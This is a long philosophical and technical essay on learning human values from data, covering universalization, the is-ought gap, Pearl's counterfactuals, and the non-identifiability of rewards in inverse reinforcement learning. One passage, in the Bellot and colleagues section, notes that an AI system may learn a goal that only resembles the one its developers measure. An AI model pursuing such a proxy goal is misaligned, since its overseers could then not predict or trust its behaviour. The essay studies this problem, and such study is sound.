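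The method applies to an "action plan", which is an action together with the agent's reasons for it. In their main example, someone sees wristwatches on open display in a shop and steals one. He has two reasons: he would like a watch, and he can get away with taking one. Kim and colleagues write the plan as

$$\big(C_1(a) \wedge C_2(a)\big) \Rightarrow_a A_1(a)$$

Here $C_1(a)$ means that agent $a$ would like an item on display in a shop, $C_2(a)$ that he can get away with stealing it, and $A_1(a)$ that he will steal it. The arrow means that he thinks the two conditions justify the theft. The plan refers to an item rather than a watch because he would reason the same way about anything he wanted.

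They then apply a generalization principle that descends from Kant. If certain reasons justify an action for one person, they justify it for everyone to whom they apply. The thief must therefore be able to believe that everyone with his reasons could do as he does while his own reasons still held:

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C_1(x) \wedge C_2(x) \Rightarrow_x A_1(x)\big) \wedge C_1(a) \wedge C_2(a) \wedge A_1(a)\Big)$$

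$P$ means that something is physically possible, and $\Diamond_a$ means that $a$ can rationally believe it. Kim and colleagues call the whole expression a **test proposition**. They judge it false, because if everyone stole whenever they could get away with it, shops would install security and the thief could no longer get away with it. So the plan is unethical.

The principle explains why the proposition has to be true, but whether it is true depends on how shopkeepers would react. Kim and colleagues suggest asking them, and apply the same reasoning to a driverless ambulance whose designer plans to use the siren whenever this would make a trip faster. If every ambulance did so on every trip, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, which would then no longer make trips faster. Evidence that most drivers would react like this counts against the plan.

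Two further principles give data a role. The first requires agents to choose, from otherwise ethical options, one that they can rationally believe produces at least as much total utility as any other. In some places, drivers expect others to pull out of side streets without waiting for a gap, and make room for them. Elsewhere the same manoeuvre causes accidents. Local opinion about good driving therefore matters only as evidence of what will happen. The second principle forbids interfering with someone else's ethical plans without consent. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car he has not noticed does not violate it, because he had planned to cross only if no car was coming.

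The generalization test depends on a counterfactual. Because theft is not universal, there are no records of how shops behave when everyone steals. Shopkeepers can say in a survey what they would do, but someone must then infer from their answers what they would actually do. In Pearl's terms, the question is mostly interventional, because it concerns what would happen if everyone adopted a policy, though nobody could run the experiment. It becomes counterfactual in his strict sense if we ask whether someone who stole last Tuesday would have got away with it if everyone else had been stealing too. The inference is fairly safe for watches, because shops with a lot of theft already lock things up, but it could be little more than a guess for conduct that has never been common anywhere.

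The formula is also harder to apply than the example suggests. It requires only that the thief can believe a certain combination of events to be physically possible, and shops *could* keep leaving watches out no matter how many they lost. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues interpret the same symbols generously. A driver who brakes hard to spare a pedestrian passes the autonomy test because the car behind might manage to stop, "even if this is improbable". By the same reading, the watch thief might pass too.

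A further difficulty is that keeping a wallet may pass the generalization test. Suppose the woman keeps one because she would like the money and nobody can see her. If everyone did the same, she could probably still keep it, unless people started carrying less cash. The case against keeping it would then have to come from the other two principles, perhaps because she interferes with the owner's plans for the money.

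The result also depends on how the designers describe the agent's reasons. Kim and colleagues mention that a real thief might also think that the shop can easily bear the loss and that no employee will suffer. Each added condition shrinks the group of people whose behaviour the thief has to imagine, which can make his plan easier to generalize. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues require the most general conditions that the thief himself thinks justify the theft. An observer therefore has to know the thief's actual reasons, and in the earlier example, twelve returned wallets were not enough to show the woman's reasons.

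### What people do when they ask "what if everybody did that?"

Ordinary people use a similar test. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied it with stories in which an action is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In one story, twenty people on holiday are fishing in a lake when a new hook that catches far more fish comes on the market. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer.

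A man called John wants to use the hook. In one version of the story, nobody else is interested in it. In the other, all nineteen others would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he can use it without harming anyone. Across this story and four similar ones, 76% of participants found the action acceptable when nobody else was interested, but only 44% did when everyone else was.

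The actual consequences are the same in the two versions, so a program that predicted moral judgments from actual consequences alone would have to give both the same answer. These participants judged the versions differently, apparently influenced by what would have happened if the others had felt free to do as John did.

The researchers tested whether participants might have inferred a social norm against the hook from the others' restraint. They told new participants that all the others were interested in the hook but personally committed to traditional fishing. When the fish would die out if more than five people used the hook, 51% found John's action acceptable. When no number of users could harm the fish, 93% did. The others' restraint was the same in both cases, so a norm against the hook cannot easily explain the difference.

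Levine and colleagues describe the reasoning with a formula:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau\,(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}}$$

$U(n)$ is how well things go overall if $n$ people act, and $n_i$ is the number who would act if they felt morally free to. The constant $\tau$ measures how strongly the difference in outcomes affects people's judgments, and $\beta$ measures any general leaning towards approval or disapproval. The formula counts only the people who would want to act, because counting everyone would make the test condemn harmless choices such as becoming a dentist. Society would collapse if everyone became one, but few people want to, even though everyone is free to.

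People's version of the test differs from the one in *Taking Principles Seriously*. In another experiment, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. Losing the fish would not affect his business, so his plan would still work if everyone followed it, and on the watch-theft model it should pass. But 71% of participants found his action acceptable when nobody else was interested in the oil, compared with 42% when everyone was. They were considering everyone's welfare, not only whether John could still achieve his own aim.

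Participants might still have been looking for the rule with the best results, or for one that everybody could agree to. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* favours reading universalization as something close to agreement, but the experiments do not distinguish between the two principles.

Not everyone reasons this way, either. In an experiment that varied the number of interested people, 55% of participants always found John's action acceptable and 18% never did. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people became large enough to destroy the fish. The researchers also excluded many people for failing questions about the story, including 394 of the 1,000 in the first fishing experiment. Children aged four to eleven showed a similar but weaker pattern, and most of those who heard two stories gave the same answer to both.

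These results help the value learner to some extent. If enough people universalize, a system could discover the principle from their judgments and apply it to new cases without anyone writing it in. It would still need to work out what to universalize. It could infer "everybody may use the hook" or "everybody named John may use the hook" from John's one decision, and Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose between such rules. It also follows from Kim and his co-authors' argument that the fact that some people reason this way does not show that anyone should.

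### Can facts support a moral claim without proving it?

Philosophers who hold that moral facts are part of the natural world have a good reply to the whole argument. Scientists' data never entail their theories either. Many successful experiments do not logically guarantee that the next one will succeed, but they are evidence that it will. Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014) note that Hume's argument concerns deductive inference, where a valid conclusion stays valid whatever else we learn, while most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. Perhaps facts can support moral conclusions in this weaker way.

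Some naturalists might hope to derive moral conclusions from facts and the meanings of moral words, without a separate moral principle. According to Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*, "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by its logical form alone, but it becomes valid once we add what "bachelor" means. If "wrong" meant "causes suffering", facts about suffering would entail moral conclusions in the same way. But two people can agree about how much suffering an action causes and still disagree about whether it is wrong, without either seeming to misunderstand the word.

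The weaker claim about evidence is more promising. Suppose we want to know whether it is wrong to keep a lost wallet, and we start by treating the two answers as equally likely. Ten people independently tell us it is wrong. If we assume people judge such questions correctly 60% of the time, each answer multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten answers multiply them by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Given that assumption, the opinions are strong evidence that keeping the wallet is wrong, though they do not entail it.

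The best answer to the naturalist is that the 60% figure depends on a premise about how well people's judgments track what is right, and that premise is partly moral. If people would condemn keeping wallets whether or not it was wrong, as the debunking arguments suggest, each answer would multiply the odds by 1, and a million answers would teach us nothing. If people were right only 40% of the time, every condemnation would count slightly in favour of keeping the money. We cannot work out from the opinions alone which of these figures is correct.

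Naturalists can reply that science has the same problem. Magnus and a co-author compare the is-ought gap to the problem of induction and note that we can state the risky assumptions in a scientific inference as explicit premises. For example, scientists assume that their instruments are reliable, and nobody thinks this makes measurement hopeless. But scientists can check a thermometer against boiling water or a thermometer of another design. It is much less clear what we could check moral judgment against, apart from more moral judgment. Kim and colleagues raise this problem for systems that learn from professional ethicists. They argue that we cannot tell whether ethicists' intuitions are usually right until we have another way of identifying what is right.

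Researchers can check moral judgments in some ways without a moral principle. If a person gives opposite verdicts on the same case when only the order of the questions has changed, at least one verdict is wrong, and researchers can know this without deciding which. Such tests can expose careless judges but not those who are consistently mistaken.

So data can be evidence for moral claims, but only for someone who already accepts a premise of the kind Kim and his co-authors demand. The premise may be modest. For example, the claim that people's considered judgments are usually right is easier to accept than a Kantian theory of reasons for action. But that modest premise would have led to the wrong answer about the 1838 vote in Pennsylvania, and a developer who wants to rule out such cases in advance needs a stronger one.

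## The view that moral reasoning needs counterfactuals that data do not contain

A developer who has found the right moral principle may still be unable to apply it. To test the watch thief's plan, Kim and his co-authors had to estimate how shops would behave if everyone stole, a situation nobody has observed. Some critics of value learning think much moral reasoning likewise depends on what would happen, or would have happened, in circumstances that left no record. If they are right, a system could match every record of human conduct and opinion and still be wrong about cases that matter.

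### What associations leave out

Questions about responsibility illustrate Pearl's claim that counterfactuals are building blocks of legal and moral reasoning. One of Pearl's examples is whether hiring records can prove an employer guilty of sex discrimination. The records may show that a firm hires fewer women than men. But a woman the firm rejected wants to know whether it would have hired her if she had been a man with the same qualifications. The records don't contain that outcome, because the firm only considered her as a woman.

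Pearl argues that a system that learns only associations cannot answer counterfactual questions, or even some less demanding ones, however much data it has. A shopkeeper who wonders what will happen if he doubles a price can look up the days when the price was that high, but something had pushed it up on those days, perhaps a shortage, and customers may react differently if he raises it for another reason. Pearl says that the shopkeeper could rely on the old sales figures only if he could precisely recreate the market conditions of those days.

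Pearl argues that a system that optimises some property of the observed data, "however noble or sophisticated", stays on the associational layer unless it also draws on something outside the data. He is replying to researchers who object that modern systems do more than fit a curve to old data, because their designers also try to prevent overfitting. Delphi's training goal was to give high probability to the judgments people had made. If Pearl is right, a more sophisticated goal would not have given it causal information that its data lacked.

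Responsibility is harder still, because even a perfect experiment may not settle it. Suppose a man sees a wallet on a platform and leaves it there, and the owner never gets it back. Would she have got it back if he had handed it in? For a year, railway staff toss a coin for every wallet they find to decide whether to leave it on the platform or take it to the lost-property office. Owners fail to recover 20% of the wallets left on platforms and 12% of those taken to the office. Here are two models of what 100 owners do, assuming they always recover a wallet if they look in the right place.

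| What owners do | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Search the platform and ask at the office | 80 | 68 |
| Only ask at the office | 8 | 20 |
| Only search the platform | 0 | 12 |
| Neither | 12 | 0 |

Both models fit the experiment exactly, with 20 owners who never search the platform and 12 who never ask at the office. But they give different probabilities that the man's choice made the difference. In model A, only 8 of the 20 owners who lose a wallet left on the platform would have recovered it from the office, so the probability is 40%. In model B, all 20 would have recovered it, so the probability is 100%. Leaving aside whether he had any duty to pick the wallet up, he would be responsible under the civil court's "more likely than not" test in model B but not in model A.

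Another ten thousand coin tosses would not show which model is right, but a short survey asking owners where they looked might. Researchers can sometimes use another kind of data to answer a question that the experiment cannot.

### The argument about trolley problems

Two commenters had a less mathematical version of this dispute under *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. One, a committed naturalist, wanted to avoid moral philosophy altogether by specifying a computation that corresponds to human moral psychology. The other asked how modelling moral psychology correctly would differ from solving moral philosophy, since a correct model "has to get a bunch of counterfactuals correct" and not just match a dataset.

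The naturalist did not see this as a problem, because a correct causal model captures counterfactuals by definition and researchers can study them through controlled experiments. The naturalist agreed that most machine learning methods then in use did not capture causal structure, but considered this a fault in those methods.

The critic also argued that nobody could ethically run some of the experiments. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. Researchers cannot stage this with real victims, so the critic concluded that a model of how people judge it would have to model their intuitions.

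The naturalist is right about correct models, but it is hard to know which models are correct. Pearl notes that every structural causal model fixes an answer to every counterfactual question that can arise within it. This holds for false models as well as accurate ones. Models A and B each yield a definite answer about the man and the wallet, and they cannot both be right, so nobody should be more confident in such an answer than in the model that produced it.

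The two then argued about what the model should describe. The naturalist wanted to capture people's slow, deliberate reasoning rather than their snap reactions. The critic answered that we can check deliberate reasoning about logic or probability against an agreed standard, but ethics has none. The critic argued that we would therefore have to check any explicit moral theory against people's intuitions, or risk a clear and consistent theory that persuades nobody. The naturalist said that ethical theories describe how people would evaluate things if they were rational and fully informed, and the critic replied that there was no such thing to describe.

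That reply is too sweeping. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, because its structure determines what would happen if someone dropped it. Similarly, the current state of the woman's brain may determine what she would do on an empty platform tomorrow. It is much less clear that anything about her today determines what she would approve of if she had full information. Learning that much would change her, and what she came to approve of might depend on what she learned first.

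### Four kinds of moral counterfactual

The commenters used the word "counterfactual" for several different things, and data are more helpful for some of them than for others.

| Kind of counterfactual | Example | Where the dispute continues |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened had someone acted otherwise | Would the owner have got her wallet back if the man had handed it in? | Inferring counterfactuals from data; avoiding harm |
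| What would follow if everyone did it | If everyone who found a wallet kept the cash, would people stop carrying cash? | Inferring counterfactuals from data |
| What someone would want if better informed | Would a patient still refuse the operation if she understood the risks? | What people would value if better informed |
| What is right in an invented case | May the bystander divert the trolley? | How well language models reason |

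Whether behaviour reveals people's values matters to every row in which someone has to predict what people would do or want.

Only the question about the owner and her wallet is a counterfactual in Pearl's strict sense, because it concerns a particular event that has already happened. The theorem of Bareinboim and his co-authors, that data from a lower layer are almost never enough to answer questions on a higher one, applies most clearly to this question. The question about everyone keeping the cash is mostly interventional, like the one about universal theft. A researcher could try something similar in a small community, or look at places where few people return wallets.

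The patient's case involves both a prediction and a decision about what counts as being well informed. The post also describes a further problem: people who try to make their values consistent may discard some of them. Its example is someone who believes both in preserving human cultures and in individual freedom. These beliefs sometimes conflict, and the easiest way to end the conflict is to give one up. She would then have consistent values and no reason to go back, but she might have kept both beliefs if she had thought about them differently. So there may be no single answer to what she would value after reflection.

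The trolley problem is different again, because the person telling the story stipulates that five people die if the trolley continues and one dies if it is diverted. Only the moral verdict is missing. We can find out what people would say by asking them, as in the Moral Machine experiment. The critic was right that the evidence here consists of intuitions, but staging the accident with real people would only produce more intuitions. It would not close the gap between facts and moral conclusions, so we still would not know whether diverting the trolley is right.

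### Evidence that people judge this way

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, traces human dominance of the planet to counterfactual thinking. Drawing on anthropologists, he says that about 40,000 years ago our ancestors became able to picture their surroundings, imagine changes to them and ask what would follow. If this is right, people have the ability that morality requires according to the objection, but it does not follow that they use it when they make moral judgments.

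The fishing experiments by Levine and her co-authors are better evidence of that, because participants judged John differently depending on how many other people would have liked to use the hook.

Psychologists have also asked people counterfactual questions. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) describes the moral/conventional task, a questionnaire that researchers have used to study how people distinguish morality from convention. The questionnaire describes an action, such as killing someone (a moral transgression) or a boy walking into the girls' bathroom (a conventional one). Participants say whether it is OK, how bad it is and why. They then say whether it would be OK if an authority said so, and whether it would be OK in another place or at another time.

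According to Olson, people's judgments of moral transgressions depended less on authority than their judgments of conventional ones. People also applied the moral judgments more widely and justified them differently. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and others argued that even young children can distinguish the two kinds of transgression.

People who agree about ordinary cases can disagree about what would be wrong if circumstances changed. In a school where teachers forbid hitting and always enforce the rule, one pupil might think hitting is wrong because it hurts, and another because the teachers forbid it. They will agree about every fight in the playground, and disagree only when asked whether hitting would be wrong if the teachers allowed it.

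This is the same difficulty as with the wallets, but here it is easy to solve. Once the pupils have answered, their answers are data too, and a system could learn from thousands of completed questionnaires that most people still condemn murder when an authority permits it. The task is therefore much better evidence that moral judgments depend on counterfactuals than that data cannot contain them.

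Olson proposes a version of the task for machines. Developers would first train a system on correct verdicts, then train it again on the same cases with the verdicts reversed. The second set would also include bogus exceptions, such as that harming people is fine in a coffee shop. They would then repeat the original questions, with "uncertain" as a permitted answer. A good system should change its answers about conventions but not about morality. If it also answers that hitting people with a bat is fine, then its earlier answers were right only by what Olson calls "epistemic luck", because it would have learned the opposite from bad data just as readily.

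Olson concludes that developers should give systems some basic moral principles that training cannot override. A system with such principles could treat a bigot's message as evidence of what some people believe without coming to believe it. Olson admits that developers are people too, so their choice of principles may be no better grounded than anyone else's, but replies that very abstract principles, such as one against harming others, depend less on the outlook of any particular society.

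The proposed test, however, measures something different from the original questionnaire. A child who imagines a teacher permitting hitting doesn't start to believe that hitting is fine. Retraining a system on reversed verdicts is more like parents telling a child for ten years that hitting is fine, which might change what she believes. Failing the test would show that a system is easy to corrupt, which is useful to know, but the system might still have reasoned well about an imaginary change in the rules before it was retrained.

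### Does morality require counterfactuals?

The objection to learning from data needs two premises. One is that morality requires counterfactuals, and the other is that learners cannot get them.

Some moral judgments seem to need no counterfactual. To decide whether a salesman lied about a car's mileage, we need to know what he said, what he believed and whether he meant to deceive the buyer, but not whether the buyer would have bought the car anyway. Similarly, to decide whether a friend has broken a promise, we can compare what she promised with what she did.

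A defender of the objection could say that we use counterfactuals when we ask why lying is wrong, or whether to lie to a gunman who wants to know where your spouse is. That is plausible, but a machine can follow a rule without being able to justify it, and a machine that never lied would act well in most ordinary conversations. It would need counterfactuals mainly for the exceptions, though these may include some of the cases with the most at stake.

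Theories that judge actions by their results depend much more heavily on counterfactuals. According to objective consequentialism, an action is right if its consequences are at least as good as those that any alternative would have had. To show that someone acted rightly, we would have to compare everything that followed with what would have happened instead. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek calls the foundations of this theory "highly dubious" and thinks its problems quickly spread to other moral theories. One reason for doubt is that there may be no definite alternative course of events to use in the comparison. If the man had handed the wallet in, the owner might have caught a different train and met different people, and her life after that could have gone many different ways by chance.

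Hajek considers three ways to rescue the theory. The first counts only short-term consequences, described in fairly general terms. The second replaces definite consequences with objective probabilities, and the third replaces them with probabilities that reflect a person's beliefs or evidence.

Using probabilities would also help a machine. Suppose it finds a wallet and wants the owner to have the best chance of recovering it. The railway's experiment puts that chance at 80% if the machine leaves the wallet and 88% if it hands the wallet in. These figures are the same in model A and model B, so the machine doesn't need to know which model is true. The difference between the models matters only afterwards, when someone asks whether leaving a wallet on the platform caused this particular owner to lose her money. A system that chooses actions may therefore need much less counterfactual knowledge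 than one that assigns blame, unless choosing well includes making sure that no individual ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been.

Blame is more complicated than the but-for test suggests. Suppose two people independently put a fatal dose of poison in the same cup. If only one had done so, the victim would still have died, so by the but-for test neither is responsible. Yet almost everyone would blame both. The natural explanation is another counterfactual, that each dose would have killed the victim without the other. Pearl allows for this by distinguishing necessary from sufficient causes, as when someone asks whether a man's swimming was necessary or sufficient for his death.

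The example supports the claim that blame depends on counterfactuals, but it also shows where data can help. A machine that could predict exactly what would have happened in every alternative would still wrongly acquit both poisoners if it had only the but-for test. It would have to learn which alternatives matter, and people's recorded verdicts on such cases are good evidence of how people choose them.

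### Are those counterfactuals out of reach?

In 2018 Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered. Only tests of newer systems can show whether this is still true. His logical point, that associations alone are not enough to determine what would happen if someone acted, does not depend on how good the machines are.

But the logical point applies only to a learner that watches passively and has no other source of causal information. Pearl himself observes that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things, and that planning programs learn by acting. A system that learns from text can also use what people have written about causes. If a lost-property clerk writes that everyone who searches the platform also comes to the office, that is evidence for model A over model B, even though the railway's experiment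 could not distinguish them.

The system would still have to decide whether to believe the clerk. Here it should be wary, because a clerk who spends all day in the office never meets the people who only search the platform. Text contains many causal claims from people who were badly placed to know, and a system that repeated the most common ones would make the same mistakes.

People do not observe counterfactuals either. No juror has seen what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. Jurors rely on assumptions about how people and things behave, which they learned from experience and from other people, and perhaps partly inherited. If those assumptions are good enough for human moral reasoning, a machine with equally good ones could reason about responsibility as well as a juror does, and if they are not, the objection applies to jurors too.

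The remaining worry is that a machine's assumptions may differ from ours without anyone noticing. Jurors have similar brains and similar lives, so they probably have similar ideas about what would have happened. A machine might agree with them about every case on record while relying on quite different assumptions, just as models A and B agree about every wallet in the railway's experiment. Its developers might not find out until those assumptions led it to judge a case differently.

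## Does behaviour reveal the values behind it?

A researcher might know what the woman would do with a lost wallet in every possible situation, whether the platform is crowded or empty, the cameras work or not, and the owner is rich or poor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even this researcher could not work out from her behaviour alone what she wants.

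They divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what a person wants, and gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The **planner** $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and includes everything about how well or badly she pursues her goals, such as her biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness. Together they produce her policy $\pi$, which is the full list of what she does in each situation:

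$$p(R) = \pi$$

The researcher knows $\pi$ and wants to find $R$. That would be much easier if the researcher also knew $p$. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones. This rule is one possible planner, but the list of what she does doesn't show that she follows it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces $\pi$ from every reward function. So if someone insists that the woman wants only to be rich, the wallets she returned don't refute him, because he can say that she is hopeless at getting money. We find this silly because we already have beliefs about people that are not in the list of her actions.

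### Three explanations that fit everything

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations that fit any behaviour at all. Applied to the wallets, they look like this.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing. Every action scores 0. | She hands wallets in automatically, and would do so whatever she wanted. |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does. Each action she takes scores 1 and every alternative scores 0. | She takes the action with the highest immediate score. |
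| Anti-greedy | To avoid doing what she does. Each action she takes scores −1 and every alternative scores 0. | She takes the action with the lowest immediate score. |

The ordinary explanation, that she cares about the owners and tries fairly sensibly to help them, also fits her behaviour. A machine that wanted to help her would act differently depending on which explanation it accepted. Under the indifferent explanation, nothing it did could make her better or worse off. Under the greedy one, she has never made a mistake, even when she left a wallet in a taxi on her way to return it. Under the anti-greedy one, the machine should take the wallets from her before she reaches the lost-property office.

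This problem would remain even if the records were complete. A policy in this model gives one action for every situation, so the researcher can answer the question about Tuesday by looking up "empty platform". Someone who could perfectly infer what people would have done in other circumstances would still face the same choice between explanations. In practice nobody has the full list, so a system that learns from behaviour has to infer the missing actions as well as choose between explanations.

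The hidden camera seemed to show whether the woman acted out of honesty or fear. But both explanations used the same choice rule, so the observer had assumed from the start that she tends to do what she prefers.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference probably would not rule out the theory that a woman who returns a wallet hates doing so and always does the opposite of what she wants.

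They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. Any explanation that fits already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. This takes only a few extra lines of code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But the indifferent explanation is hardly longer than that description, since it consists of the policy plus a reward function that is zero everywhere. For every pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

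$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that always produces $\pi$, and $c$ is a constant that covers the extra lines. Similar reasoning puts the greedy and anti-greedy explanations among the simplest as well.

If we reverse both the reward function and the planner in the true explanation, we also get an explanation of about the same length that predicts the same behaviour, because the two reversals cancel out. We therefore cannot use a preference for short programs to distinguish a woman who wants to help the owners from one who wants to hurt them but always acts against that goal.

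This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the few operations they use have short programs, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The assumption seems mild, since the operations are simple ones such as finding the largest number in a list or adding a minus sign.

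They also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because an accurate account of someone's planner has to say which parts of her behaviour are mistakes and how large each one is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Observing what someone would pay doesn't reveal how much of that amount is due to bias. People also disagree about what is rational. When psychologists asked participants about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, they gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

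*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) cites this work as showing that values and irrationalities together are "strictly more complex" than behaviour, but the original paper only conjectures this. Even if the conjecture were false, a preference for simplicity still couldn't pick out the true explanation, because the degenerate ones would be about as simple.

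### How bad could a wrong guess be?

A machine that doesn't know what someone wants might still hope to play safe. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this with a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines whose reward signal is corrupted. The regret of a machine's policy $\mu$ is the difference between what the best policy would achieve, by the person's true reward function, and what $\mu$ achieves. If the machine can rule out no reward function, then

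$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\mu, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\mu', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\mu', R)$$

So whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

Say a machine finds a wallet and has to hand it in or keep it on the woman's behalf. At worst, she scores one option 1 and the other −1, and the machine picks the wrong one, for a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected score in that case is 0, for a regret of 1, and no other strategy guarantees a lower regret. The bound covers every possible reward function, including ones no human has ever had. It limits what a machine can guarantee if it assumes nothing about people, but doesn't predict how badly a sensible machine would do.

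### Milder ambiguities

Researchers have long known that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, even when people plan perfectly. Some of these ambiguities are harmless. If we double all of a perfect planner's rewards or add 5 to each, she makes the same choices and ranks her options in the same order. Other ambiguities come from having seen too little. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an observer can resolve these by watching a perfect planner in enough environments to cover every way that actions might lead to outcomes. The ambiguity they identify is worse because it can remain however many environments the observer sees.

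Behaviour can also leave it unclear when rewards arrive. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a reward one step in the future is worth only a fraction $\gamma$ of the same reward now. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and say the woman dislikes picking a wallet up, a reward of $-0.9$, but enjoys having it in her hand at the next step, a reward of 1 whatever she then does with it. When she chooses, the later reward is worth 0.9, so the two cancel exactly and she behaves just like someone who is neutral about both.

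*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result for people who follow the usual choice rule. If $r$ explains the behaviour, then so does

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, E[\Phi(s') \mid s, a]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\Phi$ can be any bounded function that gives each situation a number. In the example, $\Phi$ is 1 when she is holding the wallet and 0 otherwise. More data from the same environment do not narrow this down, however rich they are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a much wider range of settings, and shows that the rewards for things that never happen remain open too.

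This ambiguity does no harm until the environment changes. Suppose the station installs a chute that drops each wallet into the lost-property office. A woman who is neutral about picking up and holding wallets loses nothing by using it. A woman who dislikes picking them up but enjoys holding them would still have the unpleasant part and would lose the enjoyment. A machine that had watched her only before the chute was installed could not tell which woman it was advising. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that all three standard models of behaviour can have this weakness. They also cite work showing that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, so watching her use the chute would help.

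Skalse and Abate then ask what happens if the observer's model of behaviour is slightly wrong, as any model of human beings will be. Even a tiny mistake about $\gamma$ can produce a reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale where the greatest possible distance is 1. Suppose picking the wallet up has a reward of $-90$ and the enjoyment of holding it has a reward of 100. These still cancel when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but when $\gamma$ is 0.89 they leave a shortfall of 1, which could easily outweigh whatever the woman feels about the owner.

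These are worst cases, and people may not often have huge rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate cite experiments which found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. They recommend using the method cautiously and checking what it has learned.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks only for a reward function that would lead a player to respond to opponents in approximately the same way as her true one does. This could be enough to predict her next move in the same game, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to give her what she values.

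### Predicting behaviour when the goal is known

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a different problem, which is whether an agent's past behaviour shows what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the observer can already see how well each outcome meets the agent's goal. Their agents are AI systems that choose whatever they expect to work best. They also assume that each system has correct beliefs about what its actions do in the environment where it was observed.

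Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment goes with each combination of blood pressure and recovery. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two different internal models would fit everything the observer has seen. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of these new patients and the second for 80%, so the system would prescribe the second. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%, so it would prescribe the first. The observer can't tell from the system's past behaviour which model it has.

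The observer has still learned something, because the data narrow the second treatment's possible advantage in the system's internal model from between −100 and +100 percentage points to between −40 and +80. In other cases the range may be narrow enough to rule out a decision, and watching the system in several environments can narrow it further. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

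Bellot and colleagues also show that a system's behaviour cannot reveal whether its decisions are fair according to its own internal model, if fairness means that the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour does narrow the range of possible answers to how much harm the model predicts.

All of these predictions assume that the observer knows the system's goal. Bellot and colleagues point out that the system might have learned a goal that only resembles the one its developers measure. An observer who can assume nothing about how the two goals are related can make no predictions about a new environment. But if the system's own goal is met at least 90% of the time when the measured one is, the range in the medical example widens only a little, to between −64 and +82. A fairly weak assumption about goals can therefore restore most of what the observer had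 learned.

### What people assume about one another

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Because their theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these **normative assumptions** because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong give an example that few people would think needed saying, which is that if someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, they are probably angry with you, and this is not a good thing.

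Opposite goals can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting as if he holds it. She calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and trust his confident manner. Looking inside someone's head might help, but would still require assumptions.

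If we could read the procedure in her head, we might see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate who would win, but we would still have to know which parts of her brain represented "cards" and "Bob". In practice, we would probably watch her play when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would already rely on many normative assumptions.

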